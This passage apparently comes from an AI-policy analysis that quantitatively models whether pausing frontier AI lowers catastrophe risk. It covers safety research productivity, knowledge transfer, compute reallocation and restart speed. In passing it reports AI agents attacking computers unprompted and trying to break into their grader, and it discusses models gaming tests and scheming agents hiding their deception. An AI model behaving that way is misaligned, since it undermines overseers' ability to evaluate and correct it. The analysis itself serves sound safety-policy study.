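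The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, while researchers during a pause would have every model already built. Commenters also disputed the claim that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4. One pointed out that researchers could not use interpretability tools to distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations like those in its training. The critic thought language models generalize well enough that the second kind is unlikely, but a pause would have given researchers time to find out.

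Amodei accepts the critic's point about 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks the situation has since reversed, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In an incident Amodei describes at the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. Researchers can now study such behavior directly, whereas before they could only theorize about it.

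So the 2023 argument is a strong objection to pausing with weak models, but a much weaker one to pausing with models that already show the failures people fear. Some failures may still appear only at higher levels of capability, and Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once advanced systems exist. A modeler can represent this by letting σ rise with capability. Gan tests a version where σ triples between the start and the end of the takeoff period, so researchers learn three times as much from a month on the final model as from a month on the first.

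Neither version covers the possibility that researchers learn all they can from a given model. In Gan's equation, σ depends on a model's capability and not on how long people have studied it, so the twelfth month with the same model yields as much as the first. For a long pause, a modeler should test a σ that declines over time while capability stays constant.

### Whether the lessons carry over

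What researchers learn during a pause lowers the risk only if it still works on the models that come afterward. The reference scenario assumes that all of it does. Gan also considers a version in which knowledge loses value as capability advances:

dS/dt = σ × y(s) − d × S × (speed of capability growth).

Under this rule, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of the earlier knowledge remains after a capability gain of ΔF. With d = ln 2, half remains after the whole takeoff period. The loss depends on how much capability increases, not how long the increase takes, so knowledge keeps its value during the pause itself.

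Suppose a developer moves all its capability compute to safety for the first 12 months. At the fitted productivity, it accumulates safety knowledge of S = 2.23, which divides the hazard of the next model by 9.3. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff period, the remaining 1.12 divides the hazard of the last model by only about 3. The protection factor therefore falls by about two thirds at the point where the scenario places most of the danger.

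There is little direct evidence on transfer. The best methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. That is encouraging, but moving to a larger model of today's kind is a small change compared with those over a takeoff period, when models start to exceed human experts. A model with better judgment might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case a method that researchers had chosen for its test results would fail.

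Developers may not need any single safety finding to hold all the way from current models to much more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a program in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers align the next, and people hand over a growing part of the work. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not pretend to cooperate while pursuing other goals. It also relies on small gaps in capability between generations, so that each agent can solve the problems it is given.

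This makes the time before the restart especially valuable for checking the first agent, because an error in that agent could pass down the chain. How development restarts also matters. If accumulated hardware lets a developer skip to a much more capable generation, the older agent may no longer be able to do the work the plan assigns it.

### Whether safety work also advances capability

Training on human ratings made language models safer and much more useful. The 2023 critic of a pause took this as a sign that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, and expected a government to require approval for safety projects, which would slow them. If the critic is right, a strict ban would stop much of the safety work, while a ban that exempts safety work would let capabilities slowly improve.

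The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that safety research can be separated from capability research, since the agents reduced particular failures without being asked to raise general ability. But an agent that reads papers, proposes training methods and tests them could try to raise scores on a capability benchmark in the same way. A regulator that let developers improve such agents for safety research would also be letting them improve a tool for automating capability research.

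Gan finds that this kind of spillover matters a great deal for a regulator who has to set rules before knowing how safety research works. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares 13 possible versions of safety research, which differ in productivity, transfer, spillover and other respects. For each version, Gan calculates how much a fixed division of compute, chosen in advance, raises the probability of catastrophe compared with the best division for that version. In the ten versions without spillover, the increase is at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. With spillover, it reaches 5.9 points when customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs.

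This is because safety work that also advances capability brings better models sooner, so customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety while keeping customers' losses acceptable. Weak safety productivity raises the risk under every rule but hardly changes which rule is best among those with acceptable losses. These results are for rules that keep the compute shares constant while development continues. In a full pause, spillover also undermines the pause itself.

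### Whether people and chips would move to safety

Stopping capability research does not ensure that the compute it frees goes to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project (Larsen and Dean, 2026), illustrates a cap on capability compute with a hypothetical company. Capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's compute, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research, which includes safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the remaining compute under the cap goes to classifiers that screen how people use the models.

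Capability research loses 45 percentage points, and only 7 of those go to other research. Even if all 7 went to safety research, Gan's formula implies that learning would be only about 31 percent faster than before. Moving all the capability compute to safety in the reference scenario makes learning 116 percent faster. A forecast that uses the 2.16 multiplier therefore assumes a rule that directs compute to safety and a regulator able to enforce it.

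Current practice gives little reason to expect companies to do this unprompted. Gan cites Anthropic figures for one week in 2026, when safety used about 6 percent of research compute, and so a smaller share of total compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a larger share to aligning superintelligence: 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

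Developers could move chips to safety research more easily than people. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to research, customers or internal use, according to Gan. Stein-Perlman doubts that staff can switch readily from large training jobs to algorithms, and that doubt applies at least as much to a switch into safety research. The 2023 critic also predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would leave for countries without a pause. Their departure would do little harm to safety research but would help foreign developers.

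If AI agents can do safety research, a shortage of people matters less. The research would then be easier to expand quickly at the start of a pause, at least on problems where results can be clearly scored.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gained even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability and researchers used that time for alignment. In the second essay, Amodei says the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland replies that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, even counting the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

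Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but the dispute is over whether they will keep doing so with much more capable models.

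Neither side gives a figure for safety productivity, but we can estimate what their views would require. Suppose the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent and "very small" means 1 percent. The cumulative hazard must then fall from 1.386 to 0.010, a factor of 138. This requires S = ln 138, or about 4.9, on top of what researchers learn at full speed. For simplicity, we ignore the danger that accumulates during the wait and assume that compute used for capabilities moves to safety research.

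To reach that in two years, σ must be about 0.095 a month, slightly above the fitted 0.086. If it takes ten years, σ is 0.019, about a fifth of the fitted value. Even at the lower productivity, the first two years would reduce the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Amodei could therefore be right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland could also be right that it would not make the risk very small.

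Larsen and Dean think the extra year their cap would provide is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Like Lifland, they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. On that view, a short pause can be worthwhile even if safety research makes little progress during it.

### What a measurement would look like

As Gan says, nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard. Its fitted value comes from a judgment about how much a safety regime would lower the risk. To measure it, evaluators would need to compare safety methods from different dates on the same model, so that changes in capability did not affect the result.

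They could take two copies of a model and apply the best methods available at the start of a year to the first and the best available at the end of the year to the second. Independent testers would give both copies tasks that the methods' developers had never seen. If the first copy took a dangerous action in 8 of every 10,000 tasks and the second in 2, S would have grown by ln(8/2), or 1.39, in twelve months. This is 0.12 a month, somewhat faster than in the reference scenario.

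With additions, the same experiment would address most of the other unknowns. Testers could apply both sets of methods to a much stronger model to see how much protection carries over. They could also check for spillover by comparing general abilities. Giving several teams different amounts of compute would show how quickly returns diminish.

The hard part is estimating the chance of catastrophe from dangerous actions in tests. Chen and colleagues report how much a method closes the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. Closing three quarters of the gap on a deception benchmark leaves a quarter of the measured failures, but the hazard falls to a quarter only if the risk of catastrophe is proportional to those failures. A method might stop thousands of small lies but have no effect on the rare deception that matters most. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably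 mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks exist for many failures.

A more direct approach would be to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. A calibrated estimate of this probability is the final product of the program in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. If evaluators made the estimate for the same agent before and after a period of research, the change would come close to what Gan's model requires. But calibrating such estimates means comparing them with whether agents were in fact scheming, which a successful schemer would hide.

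This difficulty also affects what a pause can achieve. Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step would be. Better risk evaluation during a pause might prevent a catastrophe by convincing a developer not to build the next model, even if that model would be just as dangerous. In Gan's model, the developer goes ahead whatever it learns, so S does not include this benefit.

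### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares how much each source lowers hazard per unit of service that customers lose. In its scenario, development slows instead of stopping. A regulator limits the total loss to customers and allows no capability to be delayed by more than 12 months.

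If the compute comes from customers, new models arrive on time but customers can use them less. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each one but also exposes people to each existing model for longer. In the main case, a given amount of compute lowers cumulative hazard 25 percent more when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as the fitted value, taking compute from customers lowers hazard more, because researchers learn too little in the added time to make up for the added exposure.

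How much customers lose depends on how much of the developer's capability compute can serve them after the takeoff period, when the developer no longer needs it. If all of it can, their share of compute rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from any delay in finishing takeoff. They then lose less if the safety compute comes from their own share during takeoff. If chips built for training cannot serve customers, their share stays at 45 percent, a delay matters less, and they lose less if the safety compute comes from capability research. Customers lose the same amount either way if their share after takeoff is 63.5 percent.

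In the main case, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent, with the extra compute taken entirely from customer service, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of service. That plan starts with over a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the range of capability. Early research protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

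The conclusion about where to take the compute from is less certain. It changes if customers value additional service less than Gan assumes, or if they have already given up so much compute that losing more would be very harmful. It also changes when capability research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's compute, because cutting that share by one percentage point then delays progress less. Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, suggest that taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less. But that figure includes free users and internal use, and an estimate for OpenAI in 2025 puts research's share at only about half.

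In a full pause, all the compute used for capability research has already moved to safety research, so any more must come from the compute that serves customers. Moving all of that too would raise the learning multiplier from 2.16 to 2.74, a 27 percent increase, but the developer would have to shut down its entire service.

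## Calculating whether waiting lowers the risk

A pause adds danger from the model already in use but gives researchers time to make later models safer. To find out which effect is larger, we start with the simple case where development resumes at its old pace, so the developer spends as long at each later level of capability as it would have without the pause.

Gan calls this the repeated-path benchmark. It leaves out the faster restart that accumulated compute allows. A government could make the benchmark realistic by limiting the compute used for capability research at each stage after the restart to the amount that would have been used at that stage without a pause. After a one-year pause in the reference scenario, capability research would get an eighth of the developer's compute instead of half.

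### What a month of waiting saves

The calculation needs three quantities. The first, A, is the total state and step hazard that would accumulate without a pause, from the date the pause would start to the end of the takeoff period. The second, w, is the monthly state hazard of the current model given what researchers already know; step hazard is left out because it is zero during a pause. The third, m, is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month of pause, which equals safety productivity times the learning multiplier.

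A month of waiting adds about w to cumulative hazard. It also adds m to the stock of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m). When m is small, this cuts later hazard by a fraction of about m and so saves about mA. The net saving is

mA − w.

Waiting lowers the risk if this is positive, that is, if m is larger than w/A. Gan credits earlier versions of this test to Damon Binder and Nick Bostrom.

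For a pause of δ months, we have to allow for what researchers learn along the way. After u months, the hazard of standing still has fallen from w to we^(−mu), so the whole pause adds

w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

By the end, researchers have gained mδ of knowledge, and the hazard ahead has fallen from A to Ae^(−mδ). This saves A(1 − e^(−mδ)). Subtracting the saving from the added exposure gives the exact change in cumulative hazard:

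ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m](mA − w).

The term in square brackets converts the pause into "effective months". It is close to δ for a short pause and smaller than δ for a long one. It is always positive, so the length of the pause affects how much the risk changes but not whether it rises or falls. The direction stays the same because new knowledge reduces the hazard of standing still and the hazard ahead in the same proportion, leaving w/A unchanged.

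This holds only while m stays constant. If researchers gradually run out of things to learn from the current model, m declines, and the pause starts to add risk once m drops below w/A.

### A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period

In the reference scenario, A is 1.386 at the start of the takeoff period and w is 0.00235 a month. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, m is 0.0861. Each month of waiting then saves

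0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

In terms of probability, the first month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points.

A 12-month pause amounts to (1 − e^(−12 × 0.0861))/0.0861, or 7.48 effective months. It lowers cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The pause itself accounts for only 0.018 of the remaining hazard, because the first model is much less dangerous than the later ones.

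The 40 percent is an input to this calculation. Gan chose the value of m that makes a 12-month pause produce it, by solving

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386 × e^(−12m) = −ln(1 − 0.40)

for m. The example therefore illustrates the formula, but it is no evidence that a pause would work.

The number comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example of what a "safety-case regime" might achieve, not as a forecast for a pause. Under such a regime, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk. Part of the benefit would come from slower development, but the group also expects the cap to push companies toward safer but more expensive designs, closer monitoring, and clear rules about who can shut a model down.

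Gan attributes the entire drop from 75 to 40 percent to the time gained, and acknowledges in the companion paper on compute that this choice makes safety research productive. If time accounted for only half of the fall in cumulative hazard, the same pause would leave a 61 percent probability of catastrophe, and m would be 0.034, about two fifths of the fitted value.

The sign of the result is much less sensitive to the fit. At the start of the takeoff period, w/A is 0.0017, so waiting lowers the risk if a month of research removes more than about 0.2 percent of later hazard. The fitted value is 50 times that threshold. The result does depend on the assumption that the first model is fairly safe. If its state hazard were 0.12 a month instead of 0.00235, with the same total hazard ahead, waiting would no longer lower the risk.

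With the fitted m, a 6-month pause would leave a 57 percent probability of catastrophe, a 24-month pause 18 percent and a 36-month pause 8 percent. The probability never reaches zero, because even a pause of unlimited length would add w/m = 0.027 of exposure to the first model, which corresponds to a probability of 2.7 percent.

The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how developers use their compute during it. If they use all of it to serve customers, m is half as large, and a 12-month pause lowers the probability only to 57 percent. If they move the compute from capability research to safety, m is 2.16 times as large, and the same pause lowers the probability to 15 percent.

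### The same pause without learning

If researchers learn nothing during the pause, m is zero and the knowledge they would have gained drops out of the formula. What remains is the exposure:

ΔH = δw.

A 12-month pause at the start then adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to cumulative hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent. This 0.7-point increase is small compared with the possible 35-point reduction, so a regulator who is unsure whether safety research works might still choose to pause.

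Pausing later is a much worse gamble. In month 15, the hazard of standing still is 0.051 a month, so a 12-month pause without learning adds 0.62 to the cumulative hazard and raises the probability to 87 percent.

### Why later months are worth less

As development proceeds, less hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce, while the model in use becomes more dangerous. The next table tracks both along the full-speed path and shows how much a month of waiting lowers cumulative hazard under three uses of compute.

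| Start of the pause | Hazard ahead, A | Hazard of standing still, w | Saving per month, usual safety effort | Saving, capability compute moved to safety | Saving, all compute to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 | 0.053 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 | −0.006 |
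| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | −0.060 | −0.154 |

The reduction in risk from a pause shrinks slowly as the start date moves through the first year, because most of the hazard still lies ahead and the models in use are not very dangerous. It then falls sharply within a few months. With the usual safety effort, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the probability of catastrophe. This threshold is month 16.7 if capability compute moves to safety, and month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

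More safety research can postpone this date only slightly. By month 17, w/A has risen to 0.277, so a month of research would have to remove about a quarter of the remaining hazard to keep waiting from raising the risk. Even with every chip devoted to safety, m is only 0.236.

The AI Futures Project argues instead that slowing down matters most near the end, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In the formula, this help would raise m. For a month of waiting to lower the risk as much as it does at the start, m would have to be 1.9 times the fitted value in month 15 and 5.3 times in month 17. Whether such an increase would make a later start best depends on the whole path, which we cover when choosing a starting date.

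A developer can also make a late pause worthwhile by going back to an older model. The AI Futures Project recommends that a company take a model out of use if it catches the model acting against it, and wait until good safeguards are ready. Doing this during a pause would lower w directly. Suppose a developer pauses in month 17 and goes back to its model from month 12. With the safety knowledge of month 17, the older model's hazard is 0.011 a month instead of 0.183. A month of waiting then lowers the risk by 0.045 instead of raising it by 0.126.

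This assumes that researchers still learn at the usual rate and that the newest model poses no danger while they study it in isolation. If either assumption is false, the gain is smaller. Still, the example shows that the case against late pauses depends on the most dangerous model staying in use. A rule that forbids only further development would leave it in use, but a rule that also restricts existing models could avoid this.

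### Lower estimates of the risk

Many forecasters would reject the 75 percent estimate. If a lower estimate reduces all hazards in the same proportion, the sign of the result does not change. A and w shrink by the same factor, and so does mA − w, so the saving still turns negative at month 15.9. This table keeps m at its fitted value.

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Hazard saved per month at the start | Effect of the first month on the probability | Probability after a 12-month pause |
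|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.117 | −2.9 points | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.024 | −1.8 points | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.009 | −0.8 points | 3.8 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.004 | −0.4 points | 1.9 percent |

From the first row to the second, the hazard saved falls by almost four fifths, but the effect on the probability of catastrophe falls by only about two fifths. When the risk is very high, part of each reduction in hazard makes no difference, because the remaining hazard would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent therefore has more reason to value a month of waiting than they would infer from the hazard column alone.

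But people's reasons for estimating a lower risk may affect A and w differently. Someone might think that the first models in the takeoff period are as dangerous as Gan assumes but that the later ones will be easy to align. If the total risk is 5 percent and w stays at 0.00235, waiting a month at the start lowers the risk by only 0.002. If m were also about half the fitted value, waiting would not lower the risk at all. So whether waiting lowers the risk now depends on how productive safety research is, though it hardly did before.

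### Other lengths of takeoff and kinds of danger

The 18-month takeoff period is also a judgment. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months and a long tail, with 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. Gan treats 36 months as a slow case.

In the next table, we change one assumption at a time and apply the same test. The probability at full speed is 75 percent and safety research keeps its usual share of compute throughout. For the two other takeoff lengths, we refit m so that a 12-month pause still gives 40 percent. In all other rows, m is 0.0861 unless noted.

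| Assumption | Hazard saved per month at the start | When waiting begins to add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario | 0.117 | month 15.9 |
| 9-month takeoff period | 0.120 | month 7.3 |
| 36-month takeoff period | 0.116 | month 33.6 |
| Time explains half of the fall to 40 percent (m = 0.034) | 0.044 | month 14.3 |
| Hazard spread evenly over capability | 0.111 | month 14.9 |
| All hazard is state hazard | 0.115 | month 14.8 |
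| All hazard is step hazard | 0.119 | never |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | 0.118 | month 16.4 |
| The final model's state hazard continues after takeoff | 0.119 | not before takeoff ends |

A pause at the start lowers the risk in every row. The size of the reduction hardly changes except in the row with a lower m, because w is so small at the start that the reduction is nearly m times 1.386.

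The length of the takeoff period has little effect on how close to the end waiting begins to add risk. This happens 1.7 months before the end of a 9-month takeoff period, 2.1 months before the end of an 18-month one and 2.4 months before the end of a 36-month one. This is inconvenient for a regulator, because nobody will know with much precision at the time how close the end is, and a longer takeoff period gives only slightly more room for error at the end.

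The mix of state and step hazard does affect whether a late pause raises or lowers the risk. If all the danger came from advancing to new models, waiting would add no risk and would lower it for as long as researchers learned anything. If all the danger came from models in use, w would be twice as large as under Gan's even split, and the turning point would come about a month earlier.

Hazard after the takeoff period also favors late pauses. Gan assumes that hazard continues after the last milestone at some fraction of the final model's state hazard and declines as researchers keep learning. If a quarter of all hazard comes after takeoff, the turning point moves by only half a month. In the severe version, the full state hazard carries over, and about five sixths of all hazard comes after takeoff.

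In that version, whether waiting helps or hurts near the end of takeoff depends on how developers use their compute. When takeoff ends, the value of waiting is w(y − 1), where y is the learning multiplier. This value is zero with the usual safety effort, positive if capability compute has moved to safety, and negative if all compute goes to customers. The claim that late pauses backfire therefore assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, because hurrying through takeoff does not escape a danger that continues afterward.

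### When the safety effort needed rises and then falls

In Gan's scenario, the models keep getting more dangerous until the takeoff period ends. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a different pattern. The safety tax is the investment in safety that a technology needs at a given level of capability, relative to the investment in capability. At a tax of 10 percent, a developer must put 10 cents into safety for every dollar it puts into capability.

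The tax starts low, because a weak technology can do little harm. In the long run, it settles at a constant level, when people know how to make the technology safe and only have to take the precautions. In between, they also have to do the research that discovers those precautions. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects the tax to peak in the middle, though it could have several peaks, or none above the long-run level.

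If developers keep their safety effort at a constant ratio, the danger is greatest around the peak. An invented example with three stages shows how this affects the value of waiting. Total hazard is 0.01 a month for the first 6 months, 0.18 a month for the next 6, and 0.02 a month for the last 12. Half of the total hazard is state hazard. Cumulative hazard is 1.38, so the probability of catastrophe is again about 75 percent. With m at 0.086, the test gives the following results.

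| Start of the pause | Hazard ahead, A | Hazard of standing still, w | Saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 1.38 | 0.005 | 0.114 |
| Just before the dangerous stage | 1.32 | 0.005 | 0.109 |
| Just after it begins | 1.32 | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| Just before it ends | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.069 |
| Just after it ends | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

The value of waiting no longer falls steadily. It becomes negative during the dangerous stage, turns positive again once the developer is past it, and becomes negative for good about six months before the end. A regulator who missed the chance to pause before the peak should let development continue through the second half of the dangerous stage and could then pause after it ends. In the reference scenario, by contrast, once a pause stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again.

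In the example, a month of waiting lowers the risk more than four times as much just before the dangerous stage begins as it does just after, so even a slightly late pause is much less effective. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak has the most influence on how hard it is for developers to coordinate on enough safety work, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives. If capability comes in large jumps, nearly all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after each jump. For the timing of a pause, suddenness may matter more than height, because a regulator who sees a gradual rise can still act in time.

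The timing of the peak is uncertain. Cotton-Barratt guesses that it comes when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, which would put it near or after the end of Gan's takeoff period. The rising hazard in the reference scenario would then be only the rise before the peak, and the rows with continuing danger in the earlier table would be more relevant.

Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that return in new forms. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers can keep using them with little extra effort. Computer security needs constant work because each change to the underlying systems creates new openings for attack. In the reference scenario, safety knowledge works like error-correcting codes and fully protects every later model.

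If alignment is more like computer security, A overstates what a pause can save, and we should weight each part of the hazard ahead by how much the earlier lessons still apply to it. Suppose half of what researchers learn at the start of the takeoff period is no longer useful by the end. The weighted hazard is then 0.886 instead of 1.386, and the first month of waiting saves 0.074 instead of 0.117. An early pause still lowers the risk, but by about a third less per month.

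## Calculating whether a faster restart adds danger

The repeated-path benchmark leaves out the faster restart that accumulated chips allow. To include it, we need to know how hazard changes with the speed of development, and how much researchers can learn in the shorter time that remains.

### A faster restart when safety research achieves nothing

To isolate the effect of the restart, Gan assumes that researchers learn nothing during or after the pause. Gan also rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

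The earlier equation for the end of the takeoff period extends to every later level of capability. Suppose a developer pauses for δ months, starting in month z, and a level that would arrive in month t₀ at full speed arrives in month t₁ instead. With γ = (ln 2)/12 as before,

e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

Differentiating gives the time the developer spends at each later level, as a fraction of the time it would have spent there at full speed:

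e^(γt₀)/(e^(γt₀) + C).

For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1. The developer then spends half as long as usual at the lowest levels and 74 percent as long at the highest ones. State hazard at each level falls in the same proportion, but step hazard stays the same. The change in cumulative hazard is therefore the hazard from exposure to the current model during the pause, minus the state hazard the developer avoids by passing through later levels faster.

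In the reference scenario, waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and the faster restart subtracts 0.201, for a net reduction of 0.173. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. The overhang makes the pause safer in this calculation, since the same pause would have raised the probability to 75.7 percent if the developer had restarted at its old pace.

We can use the same formula for 12-month pauses that start later.

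| Start of the pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved after the restart | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70 percent |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70 percent |
| Month 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74 percent |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83 percent |
| Month 17 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 97 percent |

The risk that a pause removes stays between 0.2 and 0.27 for most of the takeoff period, while the risk added by waiting grows with the danger of the model in use. Gan finds that the two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and that any later pause raises the risk overall.

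The saving also depends on late models being much more dangerous than early ones. If state hazard were the same every month, only the length of the takeoff period would matter, and a 12-month pause at the start makes that period end 5.2 months late. With the same total hazard at full speed, the pause would add 0.20 to that total and raise the probability to about 80 percent.

The results become hard to believe for longer pauses at the start. A three-year pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the probability to 62 percent, and a five-year pause lowers it to 59 percent, because after five years the takeoff period lasts only about a month, which leaves almost no time for state hazard to accumulate. Most people who worry about an overhang would consider that month extremely dangerous. The result for an early pause depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which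 they would reject.

### When speed itself is dangerous

To drop the assumption, let step hazard per month be k × v^p, where v is the speed of progress in units of capability a month. With p = 1, we have Gan's model. With p = 2, a developer that doubles its speed quadruples its monthly step hazard. Gaining one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the hazard along the way is

(h + k × v^p)/v = h/v + k × v^(p−1).

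The state part, h/v, always falls as the developer speeds up. The step part is constant if p = 1 and rises with speed if p is above 1. In that case there is a safest speed, which we find by setting the derivative to zero:

v^p = h/[k(p − 1)].

Suppose that state hazard is 0.01 a month and that a developer normally takes 12 months to gain one unit of capability. We set k at 0.12 for p = 1 and at 1.44 for p = 2, so that both versions give the same hazard at normal speed.

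| Time to gain one unit | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, either version | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 6 months, p = 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 6 months, p = 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 24 months, p = 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Doubling the speed lowers the total danger by a quarter if p = 1 and raises it by a quarter if p = 2. When p = 2, the normal speed happens to be the safest, so slowing down also adds danger.

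The larger the speed-up, the lower the value of p at which a faster restart adds danger. When state and step hazard are equal at the normal speed, doubling the speed adds danger if p is above about 1.6. For a tenfold increase, a p of 1.3 is enough. A modest speed-up removes a fair amount of state hazard for each bit of step hazard it adds, but a developer already moving very fast has little state hazard left to remove.

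### Speed and risk in models of economic growth

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same question for technology as a whole, namely whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely over the entire future. Its "transition risk" corresponds to step hazard and rises as the speed of progress to the power ζ, which plays the role of p here. If society does not react, faster progress lowers the total transition risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1.

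Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret ζ through experiments that each carry some risk of disaster. If ζ is above 1, running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. An earlier model by the economist Charles Jones resembles Russian roulette and has ζ = 1, so every pull of the trigger is equally dangerous, however quickly the next one follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides give two examples of transition risk, a frontier virology lab and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

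They also distinguish stopping forever from slowing down. If all the danger comes from new technologies, stopping for good is safest because the later experiments never happen. After a temporary pause, developers still take every later step, so the pause can change only how fast they take those steps and how well prepared they are.

In the revised December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes that version on hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk, so the safest rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This matches the formula above, where the safest speed is positive whenever h is positive. Gan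 cites the January 2026 version for the warning that a fast catch-up after a pause could add risk.

2PM goes too far, at least for a temporary pause, in taking the paper to mean that a pause merely prolongs exposure to danger and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. A safest speed above zero is an argument against stopping forever, but it does not settle whether a one-year pause is worthwhile when researchers learn during that year. If p is above 1, developers can also easily exceed the safest speed when they restart.

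A stronger argument for speed comes from how society responds to danger. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When progress speeds up and the danger rises, the planner gives up more. Once the planner has begun to do this, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Here β measures how strongly hazard falls when people sacrifice consumption, and γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. This γ is different from the one in Gan's research capacity. The formula applies when γ is above 1. If β and γ are both 2, the threshold rises from 1 to 3.

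Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect because it assumes one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. This assumption is realistic for monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that every lab has to buy. AI has both kinds of protection, since a developer can use the same secure data center for several new models but has to test each one separately. The model also assumes that the planner responds immediately and optimally. In the reference scenario, the whole takeoff period lasts 11 months after a one-year pause, and most governments would struggle to pass a law in that time.

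### The restart when researchers do learn

A faster restart also leaves researchers less time to learn between the restart and the most dangerous models, even if p = 1. After a 12-month pause and an unrestricted restart, takeoff ends only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause, so safety researchers lose 6.8 of the 12 months they gained. If development resumes at its old pace, they keep all 12.

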